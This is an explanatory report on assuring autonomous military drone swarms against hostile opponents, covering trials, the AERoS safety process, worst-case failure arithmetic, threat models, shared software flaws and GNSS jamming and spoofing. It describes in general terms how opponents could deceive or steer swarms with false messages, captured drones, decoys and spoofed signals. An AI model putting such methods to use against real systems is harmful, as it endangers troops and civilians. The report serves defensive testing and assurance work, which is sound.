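# Assuring autonomous military swarms against adversarial opponents

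## Military swarms, assurance and the assumption of benign agents

A military swarm is a group of uncrewed vehicles that coordinate among themselves and that people command as a group. The vehicles may drive or sail, but most swarms that armed forces have shown in public fly. Before a commander deploys a swarm, someone has to give good reasons to believe that it will behave as its makers claim. Engineers use the word "assurance" for the confidence that those reasons justify. Assurance is difficult to achieve for swarms because engineers developed much of the technology in laboratories and over empty ranges, where everything else that moved was either helpful or indifferent, and none of it belonged to an enemy, as some would in war.

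### Local rules and group behaviour

The usual model for a swarm is a flock of starlings or a shoal of fish. *Autonomous swarms are the future of drone warfare*, in The Straits Times, describes how such a flock moves without a central brain because every member follows a few simple rules. In the classic computer model of flocking, each bird follows three rules: keep clear of the nearest neighbours, match their average speed and heading, and stay near the middle of them. When one simulated bird at the edge swerves, its neighbours adjust to match, then their neighbours do, and the turn spreads through the whole flock without any member having a plan for it.

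A group can divide work in the same way. Suppose eight drones have to search a wood. Each one broadcasts its position and the strip it is covering, and each takes the nearest strip that no neighbour has claimed. If a drone stops broadcasting, its claim lapses and the closest drone takes over the strip without anyone ordering it to. The Australian Department of Defence (2026) reported a similar trial on Salisbury Plain in England, where Australian, American and British soldiers sent drones to a location and software divided the sector among the drones.

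Russia's V2U attack drones can coordinate with very little communication. According to The Straits Times, each drone has wings of a different colour, which fixes its place in a queue. For example, red might take the most important target and orange the next. If the second drone's camera shows that the first is missing, the second takes over its target. But a drone that merely loses sight of the one ahead may wrongly move up the queue and cause the drones behind it to do the same.

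Robotics researchers largely agree on what makes a swarm. Sargeant's (2019) doctoral thesis at the University of London, *The Detection Of Malicious Activities Within A Robotic Swarm*, lists the features given in the literature: autonomy, decentralised control, many members, emergent group behaviour, local sensing, local communication, resilience to failures, and the ability to grow or shrink. A swarm defined this way has no outside commander. Soldiers use the word more loosely. In a release from Dstl, Britain's defence research laboratory, Brigadier Kieran Sheldon of the British Army defines true swarms as robots "commanded as collaborative groups". The military definition is more useful here because an officer who gives a group an order needs to know how the group will respond.

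A large group of drones is not necessarily a swarm. Militarnyi's *Drone Swarms* (2026) lists "swarm" among the most overused words of the war in Ukraine, where people routinely apply it to any large Russian attack with Shahed drones. Ukraine's "Spider Web" raid of June 2025 sent more than 100 drones against Russian air bases, but The Cipher Brief noted that it relied heavily on human direction.

Some systems fall in between. *Multi-drone control* (2026), from the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, describes cargo drones at the front that share one operator. The operator marks an area on a map, software plans routes that keep the drones from colliding, and the operator switches between drones to fly each by hand in the last minutes. RUSI's *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision* similarly distinguishes collectively intelligent swarms from a salvo under one operator's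 control with some automatic response to threats. All these arrangements are attractive because they need fewer people. The Straits Times reported that even the smallest drone can need up to six people to control and maintain it, and Janes reported that an industry team in Britain aimed to move from one controller per drone to one operator supervising many.

A rough way to tell a swarm from a hundred separately piloted drones is to imagine cutting every link between the vehicles. The piloted drones would carry on as before, but the swarm would no longer be a swarm. The difference matters for assurance because an opponent who fools one pilot usually affects only one drone, whereas a false reading inside a swarm can spread to members that were never near its source.

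### Demonstrations and combat use

The best-known early swarm used Perdix, a drone small enough to launch from a fighter jet's flare dispenser. In October 2016, three F/A-18 Super Hornets released 103 of them over China Lake, California. The US Department of Defense's *Department of Defense Announces Successful Micro-Drone Demonstration* lists collective decision-making, adaptive formation flying and "self-healing" among the behaviours demonstrated. William Roper, who ran the office behind the test, compared the drones to swarms in nature and said they had no leader because every drone communicated with every other. The comparison fits starlings only loosely, because each bird responds to a few neighbours, while a bad message in an all-to-all network can reach every drone at once.

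Ten years on, the public trials involve fewer aircraft and more realistic tasks. Mediafax's *Noul război* reports that soldiers launched up to six drones at a time on Salisbury Plain in June 2026. The British Army has separately spent eight weeks experimenting with a swarm of eight. On 12 November 2026, at Grafenwoehr in Bavaria, an uncrewed ground vehicle released 18 drones (TV Azteca, *Drones kamikaze*), which formed up and attacked a target with no soldier flying them. *US Army tests drone swarms and armed ground vehicles in Germany* (Singsit, 2026) describes the event as a live-fire demonstration by an army still evaluating options for its future formations.

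Combat use is less clear. Israel used what The Straits Times calls the first combat drone swarm in Gaza in 2021, to track down groups firing rockets, but how those drones communicated remains unclear. Most other claims concern Swarmer, a Ukrainian-American company, and the accounts do not agree. Its US chief executive, Alex Fink, dates the first combat deployment of "early swarm technology" to April 2024 in The Standard's *Sci-fi or battlefield reality?*. The Straits Times puts the first reported success in September 2025, with one scout and two bombers under a single operator. The Cipher Brief relays a Wall Street Journal report of more than 100 uses, with three to eight drones each time. These sources may be counting different things. People remain heavily involved. Fink says that human pilots either take over for the attack or select the targets the drones then strike.

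Others doubt that a true swarm has fought yet. Danylo Tsvok, who heads the Ukrainian defence ministry's AI centre, told reporters in May 2026 that drone swarms were in the testing phase. Samuel Bendett, an adviser at the American research organisation CNA, told The Cipher Brief that the components exist but that nothing has yet brought them together into a swarm. So the combat record consists of small groups under close supervision, and much of the public information about it comes from a company with a commercial interest. An assurance engineer can learn very little from this record about how a larger and more independent group behaves when an adversary is trying to make it fail.

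### Assurance and its vocabulary

Assurance is confidence, justified by evidence, that a system will behave as claimed under stated conditions. Those conditions matter because the confidence does not extend beyond them. An assurance case is the written argument that links a claim about the system to its supporting evidence and assumptions, so that a sceptical reader can find weaknesses in the argument.

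Engineers gather the evidence through two kinds of work that overlap in practice. Verification and validation (V&V) means checking that a system meets its specification and that the specification meets the need. If the specification requires drones to stay ten metres apart, verification means checking that they do, and validation means checking whether ten metres is enough in a gusty valley. Test and evaluation (T&E) means measuring performance in simulations and field trials, and judging the results. US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires both for autonomous weapons.

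The Department of Defense stated that the October 2016 test of the Perdix drone swarm had confirmed the reliability of the design at Mach 0.6, at minus 10 degrees Celsius, and under the shock of ejection from a flare dispenser. This is a proper assurance claim because it names its conditions and cites a test that produced them. But all of the conditions are physical, and they do not adapt to the drones as an opponent can. The department's announcement did not claim that the swarm would stay coordinated while an enemy jammed it or fed it false positions, and such a claim would need different evidence.

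### Members, bystanders and opponents

A swarm in operation encounters agents from three groups, namely its own members, bystanders and opponents. The agents' behaviours need to be defined separately, because assigning a behaviour to each group is not enough.

A cooperative agent follows the shared rules and does its part in coordination, like a drone that announces which strip of woodland it will search and stays in it. A benign agent does not aim to make the swarm fail, though it may err or get in the way. Examples are a farmer's crop-sprayer that wanders across the search area and a swarm member with a faulty compass. An adversarial agent chooses its actions to make the swarm fail, like an enemy drone that transmits false sightings to draw the searchers away from a hidden vehicle.

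Whether something belongs to the swarm or to the enemy does not determine how it behaves. A member that the enemy has captured and reprogrammed still looks like a member, while an enemy lorry whose driver has not noticed the swarm behaves, for the moment, like any other traffic. Sargeant gives two examples of how hard it is for a swarm to tell whether an adversary is acting against it. In the first, a robot follows a chemical trail, as an ant would, and the trail stops short of the goal. An attacker may have removed it, or rain may have washed it away. In the second, a swarm turns out to have more members than before. They could be reinforcements or infiltrators, and a swarm built to accept newcomers, whose members sense only their immediate surroundings, is badly placed to find out. In both examples, the sensor readings are the same whether or not the cause is hostile, because sensors do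 not measure intention.

### Where the benign assumption enters

In Sargeant's reading of the literature, most research on robot swarms assumes a benign operating environment. He gives no count, so we can't tell from his work how large that majority was or how far it has shrunk since 2019. Public demonstrations fit the pattern. In 2022, dozens of drones in China flew through a bamboo forest. The navigation was impressive, but The Cipher Brief pointed out that the drones faced no obstacles other than the bamboo.

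A trial near Delhi in June 2026 was more demanding but still mostly benign. In *Tashi, DroneVerse demonstrate edge-native drone swarms in live trials*, Rout reports the companies' account of 72 hours of tests over a simulated battlefield of 20,000 square metres. The companies say that when one drone left a search with a low battery, the rest divided its share of the area among themselves, and that the drones kept operating when some lost connectivity. These results are useful for understanding a swarm that loses members, but a drone that stays in the network and sends plausible but false information poses a different problem, because it leaves no gap for the others to fill.

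Lockheed Martin's September 2026 demonstration went further. Mediafax describes defensive drones that form a barrier against an opposing swarm and adjust it as the attackers change course. An opponent that moves is progress over bamboo. Changing course is also about the simplest thing an opponent can do. (Armed forces may of course run harsher tests that they do not publicise.)

Nobody needs to write "assume that everyone means well" into the software for the assumption to be there. It comes in through ordinary design choices, and averaging is the plainest case. Suppose nine drones estimate the position of a vehicle and each is typically wrong by 30 metres, in a random direction along a road. If the errors are independent, the error of the average shrinks with the square root of the number of reports:

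typical error of the average = σ / √n = 30 / √9 = 10 metres

Engineers like large swarms because averaging more reports reduces random error. But if an opponent controls three of the nine drones and moves each of their reports 60 metres up the road, the average shifts by 3 × 60 / 9 = 20 metres. That is twice the average's typical random error, although each false report taken alone would pass for an ordinary bad reading. Adding drones does not reduce the shift if the opponent keeps the same share. With 90 drones, 30 of them false, the random error falls to about 3 metres but the shift stays at 20, so the estimates cluster more tightly around the wrong position.

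Collision-avoidance rules rely on a similar assumption. Two drones on a converging course can each make half of the swerve, which wastes little energy and works well as long as both do it. A wider safety margin is usually enough to deal with a bystander that fails to give way. But an opponent that has worked out the rule can repeatedly refuse to give way, using the swarm's avoidance manoeuvres to push it where it would not otherwise have gone.

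Assurance analyses also tend to treat errors as independent noise. Suppose a drone has a one in ten chance of mistaking a decoy for a real vehicle, and the swarm acts only when three drones agree. If their errors were independent, the chance of a decoy fooling all three would be one in a thousand. But if the three carry the same camera and the same recognition software, a decoy that fools one will very likely fool the others, and the real figure may be close to one in ten. It could be even higher, because an opponent will reuse the decoys that work instead of picking them at random.

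Sargeant then tested whether attackers could exploit the distinctive features of swarms. He simulated two published designs, one in which robots help each other navigate to a target and one in which they search for landmines and recruit others with a scent-like signal. In both, he found that malicious robots or false signals could manipulate the group. He also tried two ways of detecting the intrusion. Software that looked for the signatures of known attacks improved the swarm's performance in most of his cases, but he judged anomaly detection, which flags departures from normal behaviour, unsuitable for swarms. Anomaly detection would plausibly struggle when normal behaviour includes sudden regrouping and a changing number of members. The evidence is limited to simulations of two tasks, and results from a detector of known signatures are little guide to how well it would handle uncatalogued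 attacks.

Imani and Lan (2026) make the more general argument in *AI-Against-AI Conflict in Distributed Tactical Autonomy*. They write that much of the intuition behind decentralised teams treats uncertainty as external, only weakly correlated and not strategic, so that coordination errors tend to average out. They say conventional designs assume that messages and observations are "noisy but benign". Against an opponent equipped with AI, the same inputs may be strategically misleading and still look plausible to each drone that receives them.

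Imani and Lan describe a feedback loop. What a drone senses shapes its estimate of the situation, which shapes its commitments to teammates. Those commitments govern its actions, and the results feed into later estimates. An opponent who slightly alters the inputs while the team is replanning or handing over a task can leave two drones with incompatible estimates. The first may conclude that the second is covering the eastern strip when the second has handed it back, even though neither has malfunctioned. If the drones also learn from experience, they learn from the distorted outcomes, and the drift grows. Imani and Lan expect such a team to lose coherence abruptly, without a component failure that would set off an alarm.

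They conclude that checking each vehicle is not enough, and that assurance must cover properties of the whole team, such as two drones never holding contradictory assignments for the same task. The reasoning is sound as far as it goes, and the arithmetic of averaging supports it. But this is a position paper without experiments. It does not estimate how small a nudge would suffice, how much the opponent would need to know about the team's timing, or how often a real swarm would recover at the next exchange of messages. The predicted abrupt collapse still needs to be tested. Sargeant's simulations lend the argument some support by showing that manipulation can work in particular designs, but they do not establish how common or severe the problem is.

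Imani and Lan also hold that nobody can judge safety against a fixed description of the opponent any longer, because the opponent watches the defences and adapts. This complicates an assurance case, which has to state its conditions. A workable start is to sort what an opponent might do to a swarm into deception, tagging and exploitation. Deception gives the swarm a false picture of the world, its own position or its teammates. Tagging marks or singles out a vehicle so that the opponent can follow, target or misidentify it. Exploitation leaves the swarm's picture accurate but uses the swarm's correct responses against it, as when an intruder uses the give-way rule to herd a formation off its route.

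In military exercises, tagging also means scoring a simulated hit. TechRadar's *Ukrainian drones disabled US armor brigade in simulated warfare* (2026) describes an exercise in Germany where an observer recorded a kill after an operator held a piloted drone over a vehicle for long enough.

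## Stating the claim and the opponent it must hold against

An assurance case needs a claim that a test could prove wrong. "The swarm is resilient" is too vague to test. "Twenty drones will search ten square kilometres of woodland within an hour and lose fewer than ten" is much better, but it leaves out the opponent. A swarm that does this every time over a national park might fail every time against a company of soldiers who have jammers and know how it usually behaves. Unless the claim specifies the opponent, a reader can't tell which of these situations it covers.

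### A process built for faults

In *AERoS*, Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues (2023) describe a process for assuring the safety of swarms whose group behaviour emerges from the interactions of their members. They adapted it from AMLAS, a University of York guide to assuring machine learning in autonomous systems. They developed it because existing ISO robot standards cover individual robots but not hazards that arise only in the group. AERoS has six stages. Each produces test plans, logs or results and ends with a written argument, and the six arguments together make up the safety case. Engineers can return to an earlier stage whenever they find a problem.

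In the case study, robots run a cloakroom at events with 50 to 10,000 guests. They collect jackets in small boxes, store them and bring them back. They navigate with cameras and laser rangefinders, and send their position and state to nearby robots by Bluetooth. Much can go wrong, but nobody wants the robots to fail, so it is easy to see what each stage lacks against an opponent who does.

Stage 1 sets the scope. Engineers describe the robots and their surroundings, then trace how one robot's failure can spread through its neighbours until it endangers people, for example by blocking a critical path. A hostile agent can also start this chain deliberately. *Discovering Antagonists in Networks of Systems* (2025) lists intruding agents and the injection of misleading information among the swarm risks identified in earlier research. Both belong in the hazard list, and the description of the surroundings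 has to include the opponent.

In stage 2, engineers turn the hazards into numerical requirements. The cloakroom swarm should have fewer than one collision a day at over half a metre per second when there are no faults, and fewer than two a day when there are. If 10% of the robots lose all communication, such collisions should increase by less than 0.1%. Abeywickrama and colleagues sort their requirements into faultless operation, graceful degradation (how much performance the swarm may lose when parts fail) and worst case (the worst acceptable outcome).

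Their worst case limits the amount of damage but doesn't account for an opponent who chooses where to inflict it. In a swarm of 20 drones, the 10% figure means two drones. Suppose the swarm has spread into two clusters, and two particular drones relay every message between them. If two drones fail at random, the chance that they are the two relays is 1 in 190, but an opponent who can see the clusters will jam the relays. A wartime requirement would therefore have to cover the loss of any two drones, and the swarm would have to pass with the worst possible pair missing.

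Another requirement limits the swarm to places where people carry devices that report their carriers' locations to the robots. This is a sensible precaution in a cloakroom, but in a war the enemy will not carry the device or will attach it to something else. Abeywickrama and colleagues left out only this requirement when they validated the set in a simulator.

In Stage 3, engineers decide what data and tests will count as evidence. AERoS calls for simulations that include communication faults, cover every test environment equally and run often enough to represent typical use. An opponent won't keep to typical use, so the plan also needs runs in which someone chooses conditions to make the swarm fail. Engineers should report those results separately. If a swarm passes 10,000 ordinary runs and fails all of 100 hostile ones, the pooled failure rate is about 1%, which is inaccurate for both kinds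 of run.

In stage 4, designers write the rules for individual robots, test whether the group performs well, and log the reasons for their choices. If there is an opponent, the log should also record how much each rule reveals to an observer and how much influence it gives a single neighbour. A drone that always searches the nearest unclaimed strip of a wood is efficient, but an enemy who can broadcast false claims can steer it.

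Stage 5 is verification. AERoS recommends physical or simulated tests for some requirements, such as behaviour with a broken wheel, and mathematical models for others. A follow-up by Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous Robotic Swarms*, shows how the methods fit together. They ran 1,000 trials of five robots in a simple simulator and ten in a more detailed one, each lasting 200 seconds. They averaged the results and used them to fill in a model, which a program called PRISM then checked against the requirements. In the model, a searching robot goes on to pick up a box at each time step with probability

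(1 − P_a) × P_s

where P_a is the chance that it has to avoid something and P_s is the chance that it finds a box. Such a program explores every state of the model, which looks like strong protection against surprises. But the probabilities come from runs in which nobody was hostile. Suppose that both are 10%, so that the robot goes on to a pickup in 9% of steps. An intruder who keeps getting in the way, and so raises P_a to 90%, cuts this to 1%. The original check does not cover that case. Engineers would have to model the intruder's moves as choices, and have the program compute the worst result over all of them.

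Stage 6 covers deployment. Engineers test the finished system in realistic settings, log the gaps they expect between tests and daily use, and make sure they can shut down the entire swarm if an emergency occurs during testing. If a military swarm keeps that shutdown command in service, an opponent who learns to send it can disable the whole swarm with very little effort, so the safety case needs evidence about who can send it. Monitoring after deployment has a similar gap. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance for LLM-Assisted ISR Swarms over a Verification-Aware Fabric* (2026) notes that the single-vehicle methods it reviews do not explicitly address a swarm's mission when the evidence travels over an adversarial channel.

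Abeywickrama and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet published a worked example of the whole AERoS process. AERoS is best read as a well-organised list of issues to argue about, and the opponent can go on that list at every stage.

### From an average to a maximum

Hostility changes the arithmetic as well as the paperwork. Let x stand for the conditions of a mission, such as the terrain, the weather and what other vehicles are doing. Let p(x) be the chance that those conditions occur and f(x) the chance that the swarm fails in them. When every other agent is benign, the overall chance of failure is a weighted average:

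failure probability = Σ p(x) f(x)

Suppose a swarm spends 90% of its missions over open ground, where it fails 0.1% of the time, and 9% over woodland, where it fails 2% of the time. The last 1% are in narrow valleys that block its radio links, where it fails 90% of the time. The average is

0.90 × 0.001 + 0.09 × 0.02 + 0.01 × 0.90 = 0.0117

or about 1.2%. The valleys are terrible, but the swarm is rarely in one.

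An opponent can change how often it is in one. Write a for an action the opponent might take, A for the set of actions that the analysis permits, and p(x|a) for the chance of conditions x once the opponent has taken action a. A careful opponent picks the action that is worst for the swarm, so the average becomes a maximum:

failure probability = max over a in A of Σ p(x|a) f(x)

Suppose the opponent can park decoy lorries in a valley so that the swarm spends half its time there and half over open ground. The chance of failure is then 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.001, or about 45%. The opponent has changed the weights without changing the drones or any f(x).

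The maximum depends heavily on which actions A includes. If the analyst rules out decoys and the opponent can only hide in woodland, the maximum is 2%. If the opponent can lure the swarm into a valley at will, the maximum is 90%. The same swarm with the same test results can therefore support claims of 2%, 45% and 90%, each correct for its own A. The 2% figure is useful to a buyer only if the contractor also states A. If A includes every conceivable action, the maximum is the worst possible f(x), which is close to 100% for almost any machine.

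The conditions x have to include everything the opponent can vary. If testers measured the 2% for woodland with genuine radio traffic, they can't reuse it for woodland with forged messages, which needs its own f(x). Finding and measuring those extra conditions is probably harder than taking the maximum afterwards.

### Why not estimate what the opponent will do?

Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, argue against averaging over an opponent's possible actions by assigning each a probability. Their subject is terrorism, but the reasoning applies to any opponent who looks before acting.

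A defender's ranking of likely attacks can fail because the attacker has read it and uses it to choose. For example, experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely. The attacker avoids the top two because the defender may have prepared for them, avoids the bottom two because they may be too hard, and chooses the third.

Secrecy does not solve the problem, because the attacker can still learn more than the defender knows before he moves. In another of their examples, both sides know that attack A has a 30% chance of success and attack B has a 60% chance. Either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can cut the loss from one of them to 100,000, or the loss from both to 200,000. Suppose the attacker can find out beforehand whether B will work, and switches to A in the 40% of cases where it won't. Splitting the defence then saves 576,000 lives on average, while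 defending only against B saves 540,000. The defender's probabilities are right given what he knows, but he would defend only against B if he assumed the attacker knew no more than he did. An enemy who has captured a drone can do the same kind of research by trying decoys on its recognition software, or by training an adversarial policy (a behaviour designed to make one particular opponent fail) against a copy of its controls.

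Past results can mislead too. Brown and Cox invent a record in which attack A succeeded in 46% of 1,100 attempts and attack B in 11% of 1,011. A looks like the greater danger. But elite teams had made most of the A attacks and hardly any of the B attacks:

| Team | Success with A | Success with B |
|---|---|---|
| Elite | 50% | 91% |
| Ordinary | 5% | 10% |
| Both together | 46% | 11% |

B works better than A for both kinds of team. A defender who strengthens defences against A, and so pushes the attackers towards B, would roughly double the attackers' success rate. A similar pattern could easily go unnoticed in a record of drone losses if the best electronic warfare crews mostly used one technique.

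Brown and Cox invented these examples to make a point, so the examples show that averages can mislead, but not how often they do. The National Research Council's 2008 report *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment* reached a related conclusion, that probabilistic event trees alone are insufficient for modelling terrorist threats.

The choice of formula also affects where money is spent. Golany, Kaplan and colleagues (2009) worked out in *Nature plays with dice* how best to divide a limited budget among several sites. In their model, the best policy against chance is to concentrate on the sites where spending has the most effect, while the best policy against a strategic opponent is to spread the budget to reduce the possible damage at the most vulnerable sites. A test director with 100 flying hours faces a similar choice between testing the swarm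 in the most common conditions and testing it in those where it looks weakest.

### Writing the threat model

A threat model describes the set A in words by stating what the opponent is assumed to know, what it can reach, what resources it has, what it wants and how fast it can adapt. Each entry should be specific enough for a tester to act on. For example, a tester can't work out how many decoys to put out from the phrase "a sophisticated adversary".

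The opponent's knowledge may include the swarm's rules, routes, timing and software. It is usually prudent to assume the opponent knows the design, because people can recover crashed drones. The current route and encryption keys are easier to keep secret because the operator can change them.

Access is what parts of the swarm the opponent can reach or influence. Standing under the flight path gives access to the cameras, and a transmitter may give access to the radio. Someone in the factory or the repair shop may have access to everything. Two opponents with the same knowledge can have very different access, because an opponent who knows the format of a message may still be unable to send one that the drones accept.

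The opponent's budget is the number of jammers, decoys, people and days it has, and the number of failed attempts it can withstand. It also includes patience. Brown and Cox describe an attacker who strikes only on days when the chance of success is above some threshold. A patient attacker sets the threshold high, waits longer and succeeds more often. A swarm that copes with decoys on an average day may still fail against an attacker who has waited three weeks for fog.

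The opponent's aim determines what counts as failure. An opponent protecting a convoy succeeds if the swarm flies home safely having seen nothing, while one trying to find the launch site needs the swarm to work well enough to be followed back there. A different aim may require a different f(x) in the formula, so a single test campaign may not cover both.

Finally, the model should specify when the opponent can change its methods (during a mission, between missions or once a year) and whether the opponent can see how well its last attempt worked. An opponent that never learns whether a decoy fooled the swarm will improve slowly.

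An entry for the search swarm might read as follows. The opponent has spent 30 days examining one captured drone. It has two jammers and six decoys. It cannot send messages that the swarm accepts as genuine. It wants the swarm to miss a column of vehicles, and it can change its tactics between missions but not during one.

This threat model is specific enough to reveal a possible contradiction that a vaguer one would have hidden. If the captured drone held the keys that the swarm uses to recognise its members, the opponent may well be able to send messages that the other drones accept. Either the operators must replace the keys after every loss, and the safety case must include evidence that they do, or the sentence about messages must be removed.

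### What 300 clean runs show

Suppose the makers fly the swarm 300 times in simulation, choosing the conditions at random, and it never fails. This does not mean that the failure rate is zero. If the true rate were f, the chance of 300 clean runs in a row would be (1 − f) multiplied by itself 300 times. Setting that chance at 5% gives the usual 95% upper bound:

(1 − f)^300 = 0.05, so f ≈ 0.01

A swarm that failed more than about 1% of the time would probably have failed by now. The upper bound on the failure rate is approximately three divided by the number of clean runs. If all 1,000 simple simulations of the cloakroom had been clean, the bound would have been about 0.3%. The approximation is too rough for the ten detailed simulations, for which the exact formula gives 26%.

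The 1% applies to the mix of conditions that the makers tested. Perhaps the swarm fails whenever the sun is low and two drones are handing over a task, and this happens in 1% of random runs. If an opponent can bring about that combination at will, then p(x|a) is 1 for the failing conditions under that action, and the swarm fails every time. This doesn't contradict the test result, because the 300 runs measured how common the failing conditions are in random runs.

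More clean runs give limited assurance against an opponent who can search for failures. After 3,000 of them the bound on the failure rate is 0.1%, but a rare failure is as harmful as a common one if the opponent can produce it on demand. Rarer failures do take more effort to find. A random search needs about 100 attempts on average to find a failure that occurs in 1% of conditions, and about 1,000 to find one that occurs in 0.1%. That may be a serious obstacle for an enemy who has to try each idea on a real swarm, but one with a good simulator may need only an afternoon. The value of the clean runs therefore depends on the search budget that the threat model gives the opponent.

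The word "random" also needs care. In *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems*, a paper for the Institute for Defense Analyses in the United States, Sparrow, Tate and colleagues (2018) doubt that testers can sample such systems properly at all. There are too many possible combinations of inputs, memory contents and missions, and testers are unlikely to know how often each will occur, "even in the absence of an adversary". The 300 runs would then be a random sample only of the mix of conditions that the makers had guessed. Sparrow and colleagues want testers to search efficiently for problem areas, and to instrument the machine to see whether it misperceived something, reasoned badly or chose badly.

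Another option is to choose tests without relying on how often conditions occur. *Test and Evaluation Framework for Multi-Agent Systems of Autonomous Intelligent Agents* (Lanus, Hernandez and colleagues, 2021) discusses covering arrays, which are test plans that include every combination of settings for any group of factors up to a chosen size, such as two or three. The number of tests grows only logarithmically with the number of factors. Such a plan would test the low sun and the handover together, however rarely they coincide in nature, as long as somebody had listed both as factors, but it would miss any trick that nobody had listed.

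### Twenty drones with the same flaw

The claim at the start of this section was that the swarm would lose fewer than ten of its 20 drones. Suppose trials show that each drone has a 5% chance of failing on a mission. If the failures are independent, the chance of losing ten or more is

Σ (k = 10 to 20) C(20, k) × 0.05^k × 0.95^(20−k) ≈ 0.000000011

where C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose which k drones fail. That is about 1 in 90 million, and it looks like an excellent safety margin.

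Now suppose that all 20 drones run the same software, that it has a flaw which lets an outsider disable them, and that the opponent has a 10% chance of finding the flaw. The chance of losing ten or more drones is then at least 10%, nearly nine million times higher than if they failed independently. The 5% failure rate measured in the trials is still correct if ordinary flying never triggers the flaw, but only until someone finds it.

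Sparrow and colleagues warned in general terms that machines that share their design and training "are likely to exhibit identical failure modes", which could mean failures across an entire force, possibly all at once. This applies especially to swarms, because makers keep costs down by building many identical drones and training one model for all of them.

Nobody can check the smaller figure by experiment, because that would take about 270 million clean missions. Engineers legitimately reach such numbers by multiplying probabilities. Sparrow and colleagues mention that armed forces accept systems containing explosives after analysis puts the chance of catastrophe below one in a million or one in ten million. But the figure here depends almost entirely on the assumption of independence. Even if the opponent's chance of finding the flaw were 1 in 1,000, the shared flaw would still account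 for nearly all the risk.

Building several versions of the software is the natural remedy, but two versions can be worse than one. Suppose each version has its own flaw, and the opponent has an independent 10% chance of finding each. With two versions on ten drones each, finding either flaw disables ten drones, so the chance of missing the target rises to 19%. With three versions on groups of seven, seven and six, the opponent generally needs two flaws, and the chance falls to about 3%. This assumes that the versions have nothing in common, which is hard to show when they use the same camera or radio.

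### Can anyone meet a worst-case claim?

An obvious objection is that no swarm can survive the worst an enemy might do. A large enough air defence battery will shoot down all 20 drones, whatever software they run. If assurance required success against every possible enemy action, no armed force could field anything.

The objection is correct about unlimited opponents, which is the reason for limiting A. Engineers likewise certify a bridge for a stated load rather than every possible load, and post the limit on a sign. The US directive on autonomous weapons similarly refers to adversaries who take "realistic and practicable countermeasures". However, unlike lorry drivers, who usually obey the sign, an opponent will look for ways around the limit.

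For example, *Safe Multi-Robot Collaboration With Uniform Exclusion Using Trust* (2026) describes earlier defences for robot teams that separate good data from bad but work only if the malicious robots are a minority. For 20 drones, that means at most nine. The condition is clear, and a designer may be able to prove something within that limit, but should also explain what would stop the opponent from taking over more than nine. An opponent that has to capture drones one at a time with nets may capture fewer than nine, but one that exploits a flaw shared by all the drones could take over the twentieth as easily as the first.

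Bounds can also apply to an opponent's behaviour. Kaminer, Walton and colleagues (2021), in *Defense against Adversarial Swarms with Parameter Uncertainty*, computed how defending vehicles should move to protect a valuable target from an attacking swarm, in one case with 25 defenders against 100 attackers. In one version, the defenders know only that the distance the attackers try to keep from each other lies between 0.5 and 1.5 in the model's units. Kaminer and colleagues optimised the average result over that range, which is weaker than a guarantee for its worst value. They also tried a defence designed for one published set of swarming rules against another, which is a valuable test of what happens when the opponent differs from the one in the threat model. They report that the defence could be robust if the defenders estimated the attackers' parameters, but all of these results come from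 simulation.

A swarm can also lower its maximum failure rate by being unpredictable. Suppose there are two routes to the target and the enemy can ambush one of them. The swarm fails 80% of the time on an ambushed route and 5% of the time on a free one. If it always flies north, the enemy waits there and the failure rate is 80%. If it chooses by coin toss, the rate is 42.5% wherever the enemy waits. Game theorists call this a mixed strategy. It helps only if the enemy can't learn which route the swarm chose in time to move the ambush. Even then, 42.5% is a poor result, and testers now have to approve both routes.

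Some models blend the average with the maximum. *Hybrid Defensive Resource Allocations in the Face of a Partially Strategic Attacker* (Shan and Zhuang, 2013) considers a government that does not know whether its attacker is strategic. In the valleys example, a 20% chance of facing the opponent with the decoy lorries would give 0.2 × 45% + 0.8 × 1.2%, or about 10%. That number may help a planner divide up a budget, but it makes a poor assurance claim because a reader who rejects the 20% cannot use it. Stating the 1.2% and the 45% separately would be more informative.

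This leads to graded claims, which extend the grades in AERoS from faults to opponents. For the search swarm they might look like this, with invented figures:

| Opponent | What it can do | Claim |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing; only weather, faults and passing traffic | The search fails in at most 1% of missions |
| Unprepared | Use one jammer and ordinary decoys, without knowing the software | The search fails in at most 5% of missions |
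| Prepared | Study a captured drone, place six decoys and change tactics between missions | The search fails in at most 20% of missions, and no drone leaves the area |
| Inside the network | Send messages that the swarm accepts as genuine | No claim about the search; no drone leaves the area |

Each row needs its own evidence. The last row is useful even though it includes no claim of mission success, because a commander may accept a failed search but not a drone over a village. Busy people and salesmen tend to quote the first row of a graded claim, so it would be safer to put the opponent the commander expects there.

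### The date on a threat model

Even a good threat model goes out of date. Lanus and colleagues point out that it may be impossible to define the capabilities of advanced adversaries beforehand. In their framework, testing therefore continues after deployment, and engineers use what they learn in the next version of the system.

The entry for budget is particularly likely to age, because a fixed number of days buys more as tools improve. In the example of the shared flaw, suppose the 10% chance of discovery came from an estimate of what a team could do in 30 days. AI tools that made the same team four times as productive would give it the equivalent of 120 days. If each 30 days' worth of work has an independent 10% chance of success, the chance of finding the flaw becomes

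1 − 0.9^4 ≈ 0.34

The claimed risk would have risen from 10% to 34% without anyone altering a drone or repeating a test. So the threat model should record the date of each estimate and the tools the opponent is assumed to have, because "thirty days of expert work" can mean something quite different two years later.

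## Testing perception and navigation against deception

To apply a threat model, testers need to turn it into inputs they can present to a drone. A natural place to start is with external inputs, because an opponent can manipulate these without access to the swarm's software. For example, the opponent can transmit a radio signal, park a decoy in a field or put up a sign. Each of these tricks breaks a particular assumption about where an input comes from.

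### Jamming and spoofing

A satellite navigation receiver calculates its position by timing signals from satellites some 20,000 kilometres away. The signals are so faint when they arrive that even a weak transmitter nearby can interfere with them. Jamming masks them with noise, so the receiver loses its position or reports an inaccurate one. In spoofing, counterfeit signals replace the real ones and the receiver reports a wrong position with no sign of a fault.

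*GNSS Jamming and Spoofing Threats in UAV Navigation* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) surveys both kinds of interference with GNSS, the general term for satellite navigation systems such as GPS. According to the survey, jamming mainly adds random error, while spoofing adds bias, which averaging does not remove. The survey cites an experiment in which strong jamming left a commercial receiver with a valid position only about 15% of the time. The drone's software can at least detect this loss and switch to another way of navigating.

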